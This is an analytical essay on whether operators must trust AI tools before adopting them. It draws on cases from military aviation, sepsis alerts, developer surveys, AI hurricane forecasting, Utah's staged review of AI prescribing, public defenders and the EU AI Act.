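Almost no pilot is personally saved by the system, so most of this trust has to come from reputation. It also developed after the Air Force had installed the system, which was already in the aircraft of the operational pilots studied in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016). The test pilots' trust came before adoption, and it probably mattered, because they could have rejected a system that kept interrupting them. For everyone else, the case supports a weaker claim, that operators will keep using a tool only if it doesn't give them strong reasons to distrust it.

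Trust in the system could also create a risk. Ho and colleagues found that a display cue warning that the system is about to activate might change how pilots fly. A pilot who used the cue to judge how low it was safe to fly would be using an emergency system as a routine guide.

### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they receive antibiotics early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alert from Epic, which sells electronic health record software. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the alert on 38,455 hospital stays. Another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), ran in five hospitals for two years. Its developers published the results in two 2022 papers, one led by Katharine Henry and the other by Roy Adams.

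| | Epic's model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases identified | 33% | 82% |
| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | Not measured | 89% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% | Clinicians confirmed 38% of those they evaluated |
| Effect on deaths | Not measured | 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |

Epic's model would have raised an alert in 6,971 of the Michigan stays. The patient had sepsis in 843 of them, and only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have sped up. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

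Clinicians responded to the more accurate tool, which seems to support the claim, but the two studies used different hospitals and definitions of sepsis, and the Michigan study didn't measure how clinicians responded. Hospitals also bought Epic's model without this evidence, so the purchase depended on the trust of managers, who were either satisfied with the company's figures or didn't ask for more.

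The effect of TREWS on deaths is uncertain too. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with other patients the system flagged. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may respond fastest to the patients they can help most, or on the best-staffed wards. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. A trial that randomly assigned wards to use the alert would give a more reliable estimate.

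Henry and colleagues found that clinicians who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond to the next one and to confirm true cases. In separate interviews with 20 clinicians, they heard that trust came from experience with the system, endorsement by experts and a design that left clinicians in charge. Few of these clinicians understood machine learning in any depth. Use apparently helped build the trust that led to further use, so there may be no single answer to which came first.

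Epic revised its model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients. A 2024 study by another Michigan group found that the older version had an AUROC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 when the researchers used predictions made before staff had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the apparent accuracy came from flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A doctor who noticed this would be right to find the alert useless, even if the published accuracy looked good.

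### Developers who use tools they distrust

Software developers provide the clearest evidence against the claim that trust comes before adoption. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). From 2024 to 2025, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to Tech.co's *Survey*.

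The 2025 figures show that many people used AI without trusting it. Even if everyone who trusted the tools used them, another 46% of respondents used them without saying they trusted them. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) also found that 46% actively distrusted the tools' accuracy, while only about 22% didn't use them, so at least 24% used tools whose accuracy they distrusted. Some were probably occasional users, but 47% of respondents used AI every day, so at least 14% of all respondents used it daily without saying they trusted it.

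The decline in trust is harder to interpret because different people answer the survey each year. Experienced users may have become more critical, or newer users may have been more sceptical from the start. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also notes that respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. Despite both problems, the 2025 responses still show that some respondents used AI tools they distrusted.

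In 2026, Stack Overflow changed the question, and its answers suggest why the two can coexist:

| Answer about trusting AI output | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
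| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents chose an answer that includes some trust, and calls this a huge increase from 31% a year earlier. The comparison is misleading because the question changed. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could truthfully choose one of those answers in 2026 without having changed their mind. The new question is still an improvement, because it treats trust as dependent on the task.

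Defenders of the claim could argue that these developers do trust AI for the tasks they give it. Consistent with this, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. But if trusting a tool only means being willing to use it and then check its work, the claim becomes almost impossible to disprove. It also loses its practical use, because a designer could win that kind of trust by making the output easy to check, without first persuading anyone that it is accurate.

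### When checking is cheap

Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code. Getting a draft from an AI and testing it takes 7 minutes. If the draft fails, the developer discards it and writes the code by hand. Using the AI then saves time on average if more than 23% of its drafts are right (7 ÷ 30). The developer can therefore have a good reason to use the tool every day even while expecting most drafts to fail.

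Slower checking sharply raises the accuracy the AI needs. If drafting and testing took 27 minutes, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time. Errors that are hard to catch could raise the threshold just as high if they took long enough to fix. For example, if the 7-minute test missed one wrong draft in ten, and each missed error later took five hours to fix, the threshold would rise from 23% to about 60%.

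In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Yet about 70% of those who used AI agents agreed that the agents had cut the time they spent on specific tasks. In acceptance models, this perceived usefulness is central to people's decisions to use software.

Lack of trust may lead people to use an AI tool less often, or on fewer tasks, without giving it up. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that lack of trust was the most common barrier to learning with AI, cited by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Only 1% of respondents used AI without other sources such as documentation.

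Operators in other fields can't always check so easily. A programmer can test code repeatedly before anyone uses it, but an air traffic controller can't try out a turn on real aircraft and then undo it. An on-screen simulation could provide part of the same protection if it were fast enough and included the weather.

### Tools that employers require

Employers can also get a tool into routine use by requiring it. The Air Force installed Auto-GCAS without leaving the decision to individual pilots, and doctors see sepsis alerts on their screens because the hospital turned them on. Some developers are under pressure too. Stack Overflow writes that "everybody is being asked to get onboard or get left behind" when discussing why 79% of those learning something new want AI skills.

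Compulsory adoption doesn't require trust, but it may not achieve much either. Pennsylvania's courts introduced their risk tool under a state law, and judges overwhelmingly ignored it. A manager can require staff to open a tool and record a response, but can't easily require them to think about its advice. If a hospital made doctors dismiss every alert before they could continue, its response rate would be 100% whether or not anyone read the alerts. Counts of use are therefore weak evidence of success when use is compulsory, and a hospital would learn more by checking whether patients got antibiotics sooner.

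Requiring staff to use a tool can still give them the experience that trust depends on, because they can't switch it off after its first false alarm. This helps only if the tool is good and staff find out which alerts were right. Having to use a poor tool wastes their time and teaches them to ignore warnings, possibly including those from a better replacement.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters adopted AI in a way that depended less on either persuasion or compulsion. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with what the storm did, and does the same for the computer models its forecasters consult. It calculates a model's skill as:

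Skill = 100 × (error of a simple baseline − error of the model) ÷ error of the baseline

The baseline for a storm's path uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and a model misses by 60, the model's skill is 70%. A negative score means the model did worse than the baseline. The center scores its own forecasters the same way, so it can tell whether their changes to the models' output improve the forecasts.

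The center began using AI models in late June 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes that season's results. In the Atlantic, a Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecasts did from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and the official forecasts beat the other models. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead. In 2026, the center added the model to some of the combined forecasts its specialists rely on, operations chief Dan Brown told AFP (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, eNCA, 2026).

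The model has since increased its lead. Through 6 September 2026, it beat the official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The average official five-day error in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles in 2025, and a 30% reduction would bring it to about 113. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

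Forecasters did this without understanding how the model reaches its predictions. Lowry calls such models a "black box", and the researcher Brian McNoldy says that not knowing why the answer is right makes forecasters uncomfortable (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). In Lee and See's terms, forecasters' trust rests on performance and hardly at all on process. That trust could be misplaced in conditions the model's record doesn't cover, but the record has been a better guide to which model predicts best than an explanation would have been.

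Forecasters also learn from verification what to trust each model for. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well but their strength worse than the simple baseline, so forecasters could use its path forecasts and ignore its strength forecasts. DeepMind's model has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Panhandle, while conventional models at first favoured Louisiana, but the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

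If the model is so much better at predicting storm paths, the official forecasters may be relying on it too little. Lowry's defence is that they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. Models can swing back and forth with each update, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell reached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecast jumped around far more than the official one, although its average error was lower. The need for consistency is a good reason for some gap between the two forecasts, but it doesn't show that the gap should be 30%. The center could test that by simulating how many evacuations each set of forecasts would have triggered and how many would have been necessary.

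Operators could start using the model before they trusted it because it was only one of several they consulted. A specialist could look at its forecast, give it little weight and compare it with the storm's actual path a few days later. A public defender can't check a predicted sentence this way if the client accepts a plea deal, and would have to wait months to check it if the case went to trial.

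### Staged oversight in Utah

When an AI acts on its own, an organisation can start by reviewing everything it does and then review less as the evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, it let an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

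1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

These stages produce different amounts of evidence. If the physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 with no serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. The weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing if the AI gets worse. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one error would be 33% in any week and about 80% over four weeks.

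The first stage protects patients only if the physicians really check. After approving 90 good prescriptions, a physician may look less closely at the next ten, and the record would then make the AI look better than it is. Planted errors would help detect this. A second physician could also prescribe for some of the patients without seeing the AI's choice.

In the second stage, a wrong prescription reaches the patient before anyone reviews it. That is tolerable for a cream that might irritate the skin but reckless for a drug that could kill with a single wrong dose. The right thresholds also depend on how rare the error is, since a side effect that harms one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state is also starting pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy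 plans, which carry different risks and may need different thresholds.

Under staged oversight, adoption comes before trust. Nobody has to trust the AI at the start, because a physician reviews its output before it affects the patient, and these reviews provide evidence that could later justify trusting it. A hospital or air traffic agency could do the same with a decision support tool by first running it in the background, hiding its recommendations from staff, and comparing them with what happened.

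### Where public defenders want help

Some tools fail because they do the wrong job, regardless of how accurate people think they are. This may explain the failed trial of sentence predictions, in which defenders barely used software that predicted better than they did. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people with experience of public defence in the United States what they would want instead.

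In early interviews, defenders said that AI would be more useful for reviewing evidence than for legal research and writing, which the researchers had expected to matter most. The researchers had prepared demonstrations of research and writing tools, and changed their plans in response. A case can include hours of body-camera video, recorded jail calls and many digital records, and some defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients. Defenders wanted AI to transcribe, summarise and search this material. They saw a smaller role for it in research, writing and communication with clients, and the smallest in courtroom work and defence strategy, which depend on personal relationships and judgement about the particular case.

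This ranking largely follows how easily a lawyer can check the output. If a tool says that an officer contradicts the police report 43 minutes into a video, the lawyer can watch that minute. It is much harder to check whether a proposed strategy is the best one. Evidence tools still miss things, and a lawyer can't check a moment the tool failed to flag. But suppose ten hours of video contain ten important moments, and a lawyer has time to watch only two hours. Watching at random, the lawyer would find about two, so a tool that found eight would be a great improvement, as long as nobody assumed the unflagged video was harmless.

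Ten of the 14 defenders had not used AI professionally, and distrust of its output was only one of four barriers. The others were cost, office rules and confidentiality. Confidentiality was the main concern for all the defenders, who would not put details that identified a client into a system outside the office's control. One said every purchase needed county approval, and another couldn't afford a standard legal database, let alone an AI service. Better accuracy or explanations would not remove any of these three barriers.

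A search tool that Stammbach and Henderson helped to develop with New Jersey's public defender office avoids several of these problems. It finds relevant passages in thousands of the office's own appeal briefs and other documents. It runs on the state's own computers, which addresses concerns about confidentiality, and it returns documents that defenders already consult and trust. Lawyers can therefore judge a result by reading it, and the search fits how they already start their research. Stammbach and Henderson quote one of the office's lawyers as saying that staff now have more time with clients, but don't report a measured comparison.

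### Responsibility and participation

An operator who is accountable for a decision may have good reason to refuse help from a tool that is usually right. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which two specialised legal AI tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time. By late September 2025, one tracker had counted 246 court cases with invented citations, involving 135 lawyers. In its guidance, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify everything they take from generative AI. If verification takes as long as the tool saves, the lawyer saves no time and still bears all of the risk.

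Without a rule on what counts as adequate checking, a doctor may fear blame both for following a wrong alert and for ignoring a right one, since the hospital's records will show that the alert appeared. The safest response for the doctor might then be to order an extra test each time, even if most tests don't help the patients. Employers can change this by setting such a rule in advance and protecting staff who follow it.

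Involving operators early can reveal these problems before an organisation has paid for the tool. Test pilots helped shape Auto-GCAS, Hurricane Center forecasters worked with Google DeepMind, and defenders helped design the New Jersey search system. People chose to write about these successes, so they can't show how often participation works. Consultation can also go badly. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission answered many of the public's objections without finding out what judges would use.

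Workers may also care about how an employer uses the tool. SEISMEC's *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) describes a framework in which fair procedures, clear communication and fair outcomes are a foundation for trust. For example, when software assigns work, an employee may accept the calculation but want to be able to challenge the result. The idea is plausible, particularly for tools that affect workers themselves, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

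### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that helps courts research and apply the law, and AI that employers use to recruit staff, assign work or monitor performance. The Act excludes military systems and doesn't list weather forecasting as high-risk. Air traffic tools fall mainly under aviation law.

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe, and how to interpret its output. Suppliers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names specifically.

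An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them in the workplace.

None of these duties requires operators to trust the system. They come closer to supporting appropriate reliance, because an operator who knows a tool's limits and has the authority to reject its advice can use it without believing everything it produces. But the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias does little to protect against it. The Act also sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, so an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer but give them too many cases to check.

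These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as those in courts and employment. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which in the original Act included medical devices. The duty to inform workers will be modest, since an employer could meet it with a notice, without asking staff whether the tool does a job they need done.
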